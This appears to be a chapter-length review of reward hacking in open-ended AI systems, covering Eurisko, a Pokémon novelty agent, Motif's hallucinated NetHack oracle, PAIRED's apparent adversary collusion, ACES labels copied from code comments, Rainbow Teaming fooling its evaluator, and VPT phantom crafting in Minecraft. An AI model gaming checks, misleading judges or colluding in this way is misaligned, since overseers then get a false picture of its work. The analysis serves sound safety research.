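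Some of Eurisko's other unexpected behavior brought it no reward. During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", a new heuristic recommended eliminating all heuristics that the machine had created. Eurisko followed the recommendation and eliminated that heuristic early on, which ended the problem. When Lenat gave Eurisko concepts about Lisp, the language he had written it in, the program began replacing one equality test with a faster one throughout its own code. Some replacements were improvements, but most were bugs. Later it identified a class of basic Lisp objects and started overwriting parts of them, which damaged the environment it ran in.

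### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous for designing fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player could spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, which had to follow more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters, many with ten or so possible values, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. The battles involved few tactical decisions, so the better design usually won.

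Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts by hand, including weapons, kinds of damage and three heuristics for running simulated battles. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had also arrived at about twenty very large ships when they used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet.

At first, Eurisko changed the fleet at random. After each simulated battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote rules that would have favored the winner. It tested these rules against earlier battles and used the rules that held up to guide further changes. After about 10,000 battles, by Johnson's count, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missile weapons. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a copy of the fleet list posted by collins355, also lists 96 ships, 75 of them of a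 single armored class.

Several features exploited details of the rules:

- Most ships carried a single laser, which was of little use in combat but absorbed damage.
- A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect.
- One tiny, unarmored ship was so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. Eurisko added it to the design after a lifeboat from an otherwise terrible fleet survived round after round.

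The unhittable ship mattered because the rules allowed repairs. A losing player could leave only that ship on the front line, withdraw and repair the rest of the fleet, and effectively start the battle again. Eurisko also designed a ship to destroy any similar ship an opponent might have, but no opponent had one.

In July 1981, Lenat's fleet won all six rounds in San Mateo, California. Against a typical enemy fleet of about 20 ships, it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank 5, but it had started with almost five times as many ships as the enemy. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. In the final, Lenat explained the repair trick to his opponent, who surrendered.

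The runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one human player had come close to Eurisko's design. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft that Lenat kept in his files, gives some outside support for Lenat's account. Housman says that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles won in 1981, to many people's surprise. He complains about ships that are impossible to hit and about designers who buy single weapons only to absorb damage, and he proposes abolishing repairs. Several players may have been using these tricks by then, although some could have copied them from the winning fleet.

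The organizers did ban repairs for 1982, among other changes. Eurisko's specific designs were now mostly useless or illegal, but some general heuristics still worked, such as one that favored nearly extreme values over fully extreme ones. Eurisko won again with a new fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armor. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew. The second win is less well documented. petedavies, a Traveller enthusiast who tried to reconstruct both tournaments about 35 years later, had a published list of the 1981 fleet but could not find one for 1982.

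### How much of the work was Lenat's

Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 percent. He read the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked, so the ratings reflected his judgment as well as the simulated battles. He maintained that the program had come up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, and that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. This is plausible, but he reports no run without his interventions, so the percentages are only his impression.

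Critics raised similar doubts about AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as an example of research that produces impressive programs without making clear how they work. Human interpretation also contributed to the results. AM arrived at the concept of numbers with two divisors, but Lenat had to recognize them as the primes. In later mathematical work with Eurisko, he "hand-smoothed" most of its number theory concepts, for instance by replacing a slow factoring method with an efficient one.

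Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the representation of concepts was critical. AM defined each concept by a short piece of Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it. The code for a set of sets checked that an object and each of its elements were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for lists of lists, which is also a meaningful concept. Many mathematical ideas are short expressions in Lisp, so simple changes to the code often produced useful ones. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

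The same idea explained why early attempts to evolve heuristics had failed. Lenat had written the heuristics as long blocks of code, which almost any change made useless. Over several years he split the code among many specialized slots, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and changes then produced good heuristics much more often. The reply's explanation of the discoveries therefore concedes much of the criticism, since Lenat had chosen or built the representations that made them likely.

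In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) objected that nobody had tested this explanation rigorously. Lenat had credited AM's success first to its heuristics, then to its representation and finally, in a paper with Edward Feigenbaum, to the amount of common knowledge in the machine. Dietterich suspected that none of these mattered much, and that AM's operations for combining concepts would find interesting mathematics even in a brute-force search. As evidence, he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University whose operators had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms without modifying any concept's internal code. Shen's result shows that a search can reach many of AM's concepts without its heuristics, though not that AM reached them that way. Lenat also said that AM typically modified or combined pieces of Lisp, while Dietterich said that it very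 rarely used such mutations.

A researcher could now try to settle that by running the program and counting. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how White_Flame found the code for both programs, along with files related to Traveller, in an archive of old Stanford files in November 2023. Lenat had said that he kept no copies, and a password had protected his files there until his death. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has since published a version that runs in a revived form of Lenat's Lisp system, reportedly with almost no changes. This confirms that a working program existed and survives. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports reproducing H59 or the winning fleets, so the recovered code has not yet been used to confirm or correct Lenat's account of them.

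### Whether Eurisko set its own goals

Lenat gave Eurisko its topics, initially eight, and started the Traveller work by pointing a cursor at "Games". Eurisko treated a user's request as a task with a very high priority, which other tasks could still outrank. It ranked a few other tasks above designing the fleet, and first worked out how games in general differed from two-person games. It later made Traveller a separate topic, then merged it back into Games after some days, when it had run out of things to try.

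Each new concept made new tasks possible, and each new heuristic could change which tasks seemed worthwhile. Lenat could not have listed all the tasks in advance, the way IMAGINE's designers could have listed its goals. Eurisko therefore came closer than IMAGINE to inventing its own goals, although it still built its tasks from supplied concepts, using Lenat's rules or modified versions of them. Lenat also let the program rewrite its main control loop, but in practice its attempts always resulted in bugs.

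In Traveller, Eurisko changed how it rated weapons, but its goal was always to win simulated battles. It lowered the Worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships with enough armor were invulnerable to them, and fleets that relied on them lost. In mathematics there was no battle to win, and the program's own heuristics helped decide what counted as interesting, so changing those heuristics could change what the search was for. After about 500 hours, Eurisko had considered a thousand new mathematical concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, and Lenat agreed when he inspected them. They included 11 valuable heuristics, but Lenat found no powerful new ones specific to set theory or number theory.

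## Agents rewarded for novelty or for inventing problems

Since Lenat, researchers have tried to score how interesting something is and use the score to reward a learning agent. Some reward an agent for seeing something new. Others have one program set problems for another, and reward the first program for problems of the right difficulty or kind. Neither approach requires designers to specify a task, but they must still define what counts as new, difficult or different.

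### A Pokémon agent and the noisy-TV problem

Peter Whidden used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play Pokémon Red, a game in which the player explores towns and countryside, collects creatures and fights gym leaders for badges. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins a badge, which makes it hard to work out which actions helped. Whidden therefore began by rewarding the agent for reaching screens it had not seen before. He told Dharna and colleagues that he hoped this would make it explore.

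His program kept shrunken copies of earlier screens. At every step, it searched them for close matches to the current screen. If x is the current screen, M the stored set, d a measure of how much two screens differ and τ a threshold, the reward was in effect

r = 1 if the smallest d(x, m) over all m in M is greater than τ, and r = 0 otherwise.

(The reward of 1 is a simplification, since Whidden describes the rule in words.) Whenever the agent earned a reward, the program added the new screen to M, so the agent could not earn a second reward for the same screen.

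The agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors, as Whidden had wanted, but then it stayed in one part of the first town. The animated water, flowers and walking people there moved independently and kept producing new combinations. Suppose the water has four frames of animation, the flowers have two, and each of two people can stand in 20 places. An agent that never moves could see 4 × 2 × 20 × 20 = 3,200 different screens. Whidden concluded that "watching the flowers and waves" satisfied his objective better than traveling did.

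When Whidden raised the threshold τ, the animations stopped earning repeated rewards and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. A higher threshold can separate a moving flower from a new place because the flower changes a small part of the screen, while a new place usually changes most of it. But if the threshold is too high, the agent gets no reward for reaching a new place that resembles an old one. Whidden gives no measurements, but the effect of changing one number is good evidence that he had found the cause.

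Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for unexpected sights might sit forever in front of a television showing static. Rewarding it for learning progress instead would in principle avoid this, since the agent can't make progress on static. Another possible remedy is giving the agent a more abstract description of the screen, such as "there are flowers here", which stays the same when the petals move. Dharna and colleagues warn that the agent might then find ways to generate endless novelty in the descriptions. They also expect the cause to be harder to identify in more complex problems than it was in Whidden's.

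Whidden rewarded the agent for new screens, and it found an unforeseen way to get them. Nothing in the episode suggests that the agent came to value flowers for their own sake.

### Robots that moved without their feet

Quality-diversity search also encourages variety, but the designer decides in advance which differences matter. Sumeet Batra and colleagues applied one such method, PPGA, to a simulated humanoid robot that had to move forward as fast as possible. The simulator normally ends a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and helps the robot learn. The learning algorithm scores each action by the rewards that follow it, so if the robot walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground, its good steps would get low scores.

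Batra and colleagues removed the height cutoff to see what PPGA would find without it. They described each gait by the proportion of time that each foot spent on the ground. A robot that shuffles without lifting its feet is at (1, 1), and one whose feet never touch the ground is at (0, 0). Dividing each proportion into ten bands, for example, gives 100 kinds of gait to look for. The humanoid ended up in the region near (0, 0), which the researchers had assumed was out of reach because a robot can hardly walk without putting a foot down. It immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

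Something similar had already happened with a six-legged robot. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary quality-diversity algorithm, found a way for the robot to turn upside down and move quickly without its feet touching the ground. Antoine Cully and colleagues published that work in 2015, and Lehman and colleagues included it in their collection. This experiment and the later one used different bodies and algorithms, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one simulator.

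A designer who builds such a space picks a few measurements and allows every combination of their values, which is easy to do without knowing which combinations a particular body can achieve. Batra and colleagues reasoned that a robot with no foot on the ground has nothing to push against. That is roughly true of an upright robot, and the height cutoff had always kept theirs upright. Once they removed the cutoff, the robot could push with other parts of its body, which their two measurements did not describe.

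Dharna and colleagues introduce this as a case of agents bypassing guardrails. That description is a little misleading, because Batra and colleagues had removed the guardrail themselves to see what would happen, and the sliding gait was a legitimate result. The case is still relevant to proposals to restrict the goals a system can set, because Batra and colleagues had listed every combination of foot contact beforehand, and the robot surprised them while using only those combinations.

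### Motif and the hallucinated oracle

Counting new screens or sorting gaits doesn't measure whether an event is useful. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, Meta's Llama 2, to judge this in NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different each time. The game often displays short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers showed Llama 2 pairs of these messages and asked it to pick the one that suggested better progress or decline to choose.

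They then trained a smaller network to give each message a number r that agreed with these preferences. It treated the probability that the model prefers message 1 to message 2 as

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Equal numbers give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent. The agent received r as a reward when the message appeared, except that messages in the lower half of the range gave no reward. The reward for a repeated message was divided by N³, where N is the number of times it had appeared in that game. The second appearance gave an eighth of the initial reward, and the third gave a twenty-seventh. The total reward for a message in one game was at most about 1.2 times its initial reward, however often it recurred.

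Dividing by N³ gave some protection against the trap that caught Whidden's agent. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this division, their agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favored messages about armor and weapons. A good player would want to use these items, but this version of the game did not give the agent the actions to do so.

With the division in place, an agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also played more like a person. Players start NetHack with a pet, and killing it earns points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 percent of games. The agent trained on preferences did so in about 33 percent, though its rate varied widely between training runs.

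The researchers then gave the agent a large extra reward for reaching the oracle, a character somewhere below the fifth level of the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30 percent of the time according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues. But when the researchers watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

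It had found another way to complete the task:

1. It survived, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. Monsters then appeared on the screen as other, randomly chosen characters.
3. It approached another monster without attacking, although the monster might attack it.
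4. If it survived for long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The software checked only whether a neighboring character appeared to be the oracle, so it recorded a success.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that produce acceptable behavior separately can produce unwanted behavior together. The agent trained on the oracle reward alone did not discover the trick, but it made no real progress towards the oracle by any route, so its behavior is weak evidence that the oracle reward was safe on its own. The faulty check was part of that reward from the start, and it seems more likely that Llama 2's preferences made the agent good enough at NetHack to discover the fault. Llama 2 gave high ratings to several messages about killing monsters and several that offered the player a corpse to eat, which would have encouraged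 the first steps of the route.

Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with almost no change in meaning, and the resulting agent learned to descend the dungeon and find the real oracle. In the second, they kept the original wording but counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still reached the oracle, though less often. The preferences therefore helped with the intended solution as well as the exploit, and a small change in wording could determine which one the agent learned, in a way that would have been hard to predict from the instructions.

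The agent's behavior still served the end the researchers had rewarded. Hallucinating may have become an intermediate goal, since the agent waited a long time for the mold and stopped attacking monsters once it had eaten. But a network that had simply learned which action tends to lead to reward in each situation would behave the same way, and the researchers do not claim to have found a represented goal.

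### PAIRED and the measurement of difficulty

In the cases so far, people had built the world in which the agent acted. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted to automate that too. A designer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program called the adversary fills them in. Placing walls at random rarely produces interesting mazes. Rewarding the adversary when the learner fails is worse, because the adversary can wall in the goal.

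Their method, PAIRED, trains two agents on each maze. The protagonist is the agent the researchers care about, and the antagonist is there for comparison. The adversary is rewarded for the difference between their returns, where a return is the total reward an agent collects:

estimated regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return.

Regret is normally the gap between the best possible result and the actual one. The best possible result is usually unknown, so the antagonist's return is used instead. The antagonist is trained to widen the gap, and the protagonist to close it.

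Suppose that an agent scores up to 1 for reaching the goal, and more for reaching it quickly. The numbers below are invented.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long, winding route | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The adversary does best with the short detour, which the antagonist can solve but the protagonist mostly cannot. It gains nothing from the trivial maze or the impossible one. If the protagonist improves to 0.75 on the detour, the gap between the two agents falls to 0.05, and the adversary does better by building the winding route. The protagonist therefore gets gradually harder mazes without anyone having to plan them.

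This worked well in the published experiments, where Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against an adversary that was trained only to make them fail, and 0 percent for agents trained on random mazes.

The regret estimate has a weakness when luck affects the result. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues had each agent try an environment several times, and subtracted the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent gets 1 or 0. If the antagonist has four attempts, its best return will be 1 with probability 15/16, or about 0.94, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The estimated regret then averages about 0.44 even though the agents are equally good, and training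 cannot lower it. This example is arithmetic, not an experimental finding, but it shows that randomness can inflate a measure of difficulty, much as a noisy TV inflates a novelty reward.

Dharna and colleagues report that training failed when they tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with an adversary that could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. The adversary seemed to apply much stronger forces to the protagonist and to make things easier for the antagonist.

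A maze is finished before either agent enters it, so both face the same walls, but an adversary that acts during the attempt can respond to each agent's behavior. Suppose both agents would score 60 under equal forces, which gives an estimated regret of zero. If the adversary hinders the protagonist until it scores 10 and helps the antagonist reach 90, the estimate rises to 80. It no longer measures how much the protagonist could improve, because the formula assumes that both agents faced the same conditions.

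Dennis and colleagues intended some of this cooperation between the adversary and the antagonist. PAIRED rewards both for the same thing, and the mathematical argument for the method assumes that they coordinate. The researchers did not intend the adversary to treat the antagonist and the protagonist differently.

The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions that the adversary would recognize. The organisms in Ofria's experiment likewise responded to a difference between two environments that he had meant to be equivalent. The researchers could have tested whether unequal treatment caused the gap between the agents by recording the forces applied to one and replaying them to the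 other. If it did, the gap should shrink. Without such a result, "collusion" is a reasonable interpretation of the behavior but not a demonstrated mechanism.

The original paper also describes an experiment in which an adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a one-legged hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues report that PAIRED succeeded there, and that the trained hopper coped better with changes in mass and friction than one trained against an unrestricted adversary. The account of the failure, which appeared only in 2026, does not explain how the two experiments are related, so it is still unclear under what conditions the problem arises.

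### Contests with a fixed rule for winning

When Sims's creatures fell over to gain speed, the score was a poor measure of their performance. In PAIRED, the score also determined what the agents would practice next. If a measure of difficulty used this way is inflated, the learner may get a run of impossible tasks and learn nothing from them, while the score that is supposed to track useful challenges keeps rising. Gaming such a measure damages the training as well as misleading the researcher about it.

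Self-play also generates a series of harder problems, without needing a separate measure of difficulty. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. David Silver, who led the work, recalled in an interview that it rediscovered the standard corner sequences people had developed over many centuries. It later abandoned some for sequences of its own, which professionals now study. The rules of Go determined the winner of each game, and neither side could change them.

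But a fixed rule for winning does not prevent other exploits. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable walls, boxes and ramps. An early version of the world had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

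The teams then produced the kind of escalation Baker and colleagues had hoped for. Hiders used boxes to barricade themselves into rooms, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Eventually, seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. Hiders also found that they could get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which forced it through the outer wall.

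Dharna and colleagues note that the researchers had wanted inventive strategies that did not rely on flaws in the physics. Like Sims's twitching swimmers, the agents exploited the simulated world but left the measure of success intact, since the outcome of each game still depended on whether the seekers found the hiders. Competition probably made the agents more likely to find such flaws, because each team had a reason to look for a new advantage whenever the other caught up.

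### Problems that a language model judges

Go has rules that determine who wins, but many properties of a problem have no such rule. ACES, a system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, is designed to generate programming puzzles that are as varied as possible. It describes each puzzle by which of ten programming skills it requires, such as recursion or handling text. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and ACES searches for puzzles for all of them.

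The system first chooses a combination of skills and prompts a language model, the generator, to write a Python puzzle that requires them, along with a solution. It then checks that the code is correct. A second language model, the labeler, reads the code and lists the skills the puzzle requires, and the system files the puzzle under the combination the labeler listed. In a good run, the archive gradually fills with puzzles that require different skills.

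In one experiment, Pourcel and colleagues started ACES with only three puzzles. The generator began to open its code with a comment listing an impressive set of skills, although the code itself was simple and had little to do with them. The labeler copied the skills from the comment, so most of the archive filled up and the system appeared to have produced a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

The researchers fixed this by removing the generator's descriptions, so the labeler had only the Python solution to judge. This fix is more targeted than using a better labeler because it removes the channel through which the generator could influence the labeler's verdict. The labels can still be wrong, since the labeler can misread code.

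Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying about the puzzles, but their account does not establish that it intended to mislead. The system had prompted the generator for a puzzle involving certain skills, and programmers often begin a file with a comment stating its purpose. A model that imitates them might repeat the request in a comment and then write a poor puzzle. The labeler's mistake would make the poor puzzle look like a success whether or not the generator intended to mislead.

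The correctness check did not fail in the same way, because a comment cannot change whether a program runs and gives the right answer. The weak point was the measure of variety, which depended on a model's reading of text that another model had written. LMA3, the text-based kitchen agent, relied even more heavily on judgments made by models.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues ran into a related problem with Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system that searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Developers use such prompts to find weaknesses before other people do. The system kept an archive of different attacks and repeatedly modified them. A separate evaluator model estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search favored prompts with high estimates.

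The search found prompts that worked, but it also found strange text unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. The evaluator classified safe answers to this text as unsafe, so the archive filled with attacks that did nothing. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that his team then switched to a judge that compared answers with one another instead of scoring them one at a time. This judge was harder to fool, though he does not claim it was impossible.

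In both systems, the archive looked most successful when it was least useful. A researcher who only counted filled categories in ACES, or high scores in Rainbow Teaming, would not have suspected a problem. Somebody had to read the puzzles and the answers to see the failures. That is easy with a few hundred examples but harder in a system meant to produce new problems indefinitely, which is one reason designers use a language model as the judge.

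## Voyager and other Minecraft agents

Minecraft has no fixed objective, so an agent that plays it must get its tasks from somewhere else. A player begins with nothing in a large landscape made of blocks and can explore, collect materials, fight monsters or build. Many items require earlier ones. To mine stone, for example, a player needs a wooden pickaxe, which is made of planks and sticks that come from trees. A stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds.

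*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes Voyager, an agent that used language models to supply its tasks, write a program for each task and judge whether the program had worked.

### From a proposed task to a stored skill

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 for most of the work, without retraining it. They gave it separate instructions for three roles, which were a curriculum that chose the next task, a programmer that wrote JavaScript code for it, and a critic that checked the result. GPT-4 received text descriptions rather than images. Its programs could call ready-made commands for mining a block, crafting an item or attacking a creature.

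Before choosing a task, the curriculum receives the player's inventory and position, the blocks nearby, and lists of the tasks Voyager has completed or failed. After the first few tasks, Voyager adds details such as nearby creatures, health and the time of day. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, supplies background by writing questions about the game and answering them.

Suppose the curriculum proposes making a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes a program, and Voyager runs it in the game. In an example from the paper, the game returned messages that the player needed two more sticks to make the shovel and two more planks to make sticks. Given these messages, GPT-4 wrote code that checks for sticks and planks and cuts wood if there are too few. The critic then looks at the player's possessions and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic suggests a correction. After four failed attempts,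 Voyager asks for another task, and the curriculum can return to the failed one later.

If the critic accepts the result, Voyager stores the program in a skill library. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and another model turns the description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. For each new task, Voyager finds the five programs whose descriptions best fit the task and includes them in GPT-4's instructions. When Wang and colleagues checked 309 of these searches, the right skill was among the five 96.5 percent of the time.

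A stored program for smelting iron shows how Voyager reuses skills. It first checks whether the player has a furnace and, if not, runs a separate program that makes one from cobblestone. It then places the furnace in an empty space beside the player and smelts five pieces of raw iron, using coal as fuel. GPT-4 did not have to work out again how to make a furnace, and a later program for making iron armor could call the smelting program.

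### Results with the models of 2023

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 rounds of code-writing each. It collected 63, 58 and 67 different items. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that breaks a goal into steps, averaged about 19, although Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to Minecraft themselves. Voyager also traveled 2.3 times as far as the other agents they tried. The next table gives the average number of rounds before each system made its first tool of each kind.

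| System | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

The researchers removed or replaced Voyager's parts one at a time to find out which mattered. The curriculum made the largest difference. When they replaced it with a random choice from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, the agent found 93 percent fewer different items. All 101 were obtainable, so the problem was probably the order. A random choice might call for a diamond sword before the player has any wood. A handwritten list of ten tasks also did worse than GPT-4's curriculum, but that list led straight to a diamond, so it was poorly suited to a test of how many different items an agent could find.

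Voyager found 73 percent fewer items without the critic. Without the skill library, it progressed early but tended to level off later. The library's benefit was smaller when Wang and colleagues put the player in a new world and assigned it four unfamiliar tasks. Voyager completed all 12 attempts, and the version without a library completed 11. The version without a library usually took longer, averaging 36 rounds to make a diamond pickaxe, compared with 19 for Voyager.

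Three runs are too few to measure these differences precisely. The results also come from language models from early 2023. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, so an agent using a model that writes even better code might depend less on a critic or a library.

### Errors that Wang and colleagues reported

Voyager's documented surprises were mostly mistakes. Its curriculum sometimes proposed making a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. When writing code, Voyager tried to make an "acacia axe", although players could make only a general wooden axe from acacia wood. It also tended to use cobblestone, which does not burn in Minecraft, as fuel, and sometimes called commands that did not exist.

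The copper sword resembles IMAGINE's attempt to grow a lamp. Minecraft had copper, as well as iron and golden swords, so a copper sword was a reasonable guess. But GPT-4 had combined familiar words into an impossible goal, because the game had no such item. GPT-4 corrected some of these mistakes quickly using the game's error messages. After an error message that no acacia axe existed, it rewrote the program to make a wooden one.

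The critic also made mistakes. Spiders can drop string when they die, but the critic sometimes failed to recognize the string as a sign that the player had killed one. Because of this error, Voyager repeated or abandoned a task it had already completed.

Accepting a failed attempt would be a more serious error, because Voyager stores whatever the critic accepts. Wang and colleagues gave the critic examples of correct judgments, and in one of them, rotten flesh in the player's inventory counts as proof that the player killed a zombie. A player that already had some rotten flesh could pass this test without fighting. Wang and colleagues do not report that Voyager exploited this weakness or pursued any goal at odds with its instructions.

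### Whether Voyager invented its goals

Wang and colleagues set the overall goal in the curriculum's instructions, writing "my ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible" and adding that the player also wanted to accomplish diverse tasks and become the best Minecraft player in the world. The individual tasks were intermediate goals.

They also required each task to be a short phrase such as "Mine [quantity] [block]", with similar patterns for crafting, smelting, killing, cooking and equipping. They prohibited placing, building, planting and trading, mainly because the critic could not see the world and so could not reliably check whether, for example, the player had dug a hole of the right shape.

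There is still a case that Voyager invented goals. Nobody gave it a list of tasks, and the patterns ended with "etc.", so they were examples rather than a complete grammar like the one IMAGINE's designers wrote. The skill library contains a program for catching five fish safely and another for mining ten blocks of a certain stone below a certain depth. Fishing, safety and depth do not appear in the patterns. GPT-4 also adapted its tasks to what was nearby and to what the player could already do, which the designers could not have worked out in advance for every landscape.

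But GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues found that a reference wiki was optional because GPT-3.5 already had good knowledge of the game, and GPT-4 probably did too. Guides to the game explain what players usually collect and in what order. Voyager's three runs began in different landscapes, yet 30 items appear in all three lists of results, including an iron pickaxe, an iron sword, a shield and a full suit of iron armor. An ordinary player would try to get roughly the same things. Some overlap is unavoidable because some items are needed to get others, but Voyager did not need armor to reach diamonds.

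The second explanation fits better. Voyager chose sensible tasks from a range largely determined by its instructions, the game and GPT-4's training text. The designers had not formally defined this range of goals, so some tasks could be new to them. Choosing such tasks is a weaker kind of invention than adopting a purpose that the instructions did not suggest. A game that no model had read about would provide a more informative test, and the researchers who built Eko tried to use one.

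Smyth and Suglia (2025) show in *VoyagerVision* how much the instructions mattered. They replaced the lines that discouraged building with ones that encouraged it, and gave the models screenshots from the player's viewpoint. They also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can interpret images. The new agent proposed and completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds. An observer who did not know the instructions had changed might have concluded that the better model had started building on its own initiative.

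Smyth and Suglia changed the instructions, the model and the images together in that experiment, so it does not isolate the effect of the instructions. They also tested GPT-4o separately, with only the prompt changes it needed to work, and it collected materials more slowly than the original Voyager. It took an average of 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with 6, and made an iron one in only two of three runs. The newer model alone did not improve the agent, possibly because Wang and colleagues had written their instructions for a different model.

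Screenshots did not make the critic fully reliable either. In a set of assigned building tests, it reported 20 successes in 50 attempts, but Smyth and Suglia confirmed only 18 when they checked by hand. Both false successes were pyramids. An agent running unattended would have stored those two faulty programs as skills.

Voyager was also probably not open-ended in the strict sense. Sheth and colleagues mention agents with automated curricula and skill libraries as examples of open-ended learning, but their definition requires a system to keep producing novelty. No run of 160 rounds could show that Voyager would do so, and an agent that only collects items is unlikely to, because Minecraft has a fixed list of them. In *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the developer Altera, 49 agents explored Minecraft for four hours. Together they found about 320 of its roughly 1,000 items, and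 repeated runs leveled off at about the same number. Buildings offer more room for novelty because players can arrange blocks in an enormous number of ways.

### Phantom crafting

GPT-4 did not learn from rewards while it played, so Voyager had little opportunity to get better at exploiting its critic. In the earlier *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent, first using recordings of people playing and then with rewards. The agent found a flaw in how they detected success.

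The agent used a virtual keyboard and mouse and saw only the screen. Online videos show what happens in a game but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer actions from video. They used this model to infer the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second model, the foundation model, to imitate the players.

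They then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. A single reward at the end would have been almost impossible to find by trial and error, so they rewarded each item along the way. The first crafting table, which players need to make most tools, was worth 1 point. Each log was worth 1/8 of a point, up to eight logs, and later items such as iron ingots were worth more.

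Dharna and colleagues report that the agent found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. Minecraft has a recipe book that helps players arrange their ingredients. If the agent clicked on an item in the book and closed the inventory before the ingredients had moved into place, the item appeared in the inventory. The agent had not spent any materials and could not use the item. But the reward software checked the inventory for new items, so it rewarded the agent as if it had crafted a real one.

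Baker and colleagues had used possession of a crafting table as evidence that the agent had made one. They had not foreseen that the agent could earn the reward by phantom crafting. Phantom crafting also interfered with later learning, because the agent could not use a phantom table to make a wooden pickaxe and so could not mine stone.

Accounts differ on how much harm this did. Dharna and colleagues write that an agent trained directly from the foundation model failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe, and that the researchers considered phantom crafting the main reason. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, however, such an agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, which requires working pickaxes. That paper attributes the agent's later failure to smelt iron to how rarely the foundation model did so by itself. The two accounts may describe different stages of the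 project.

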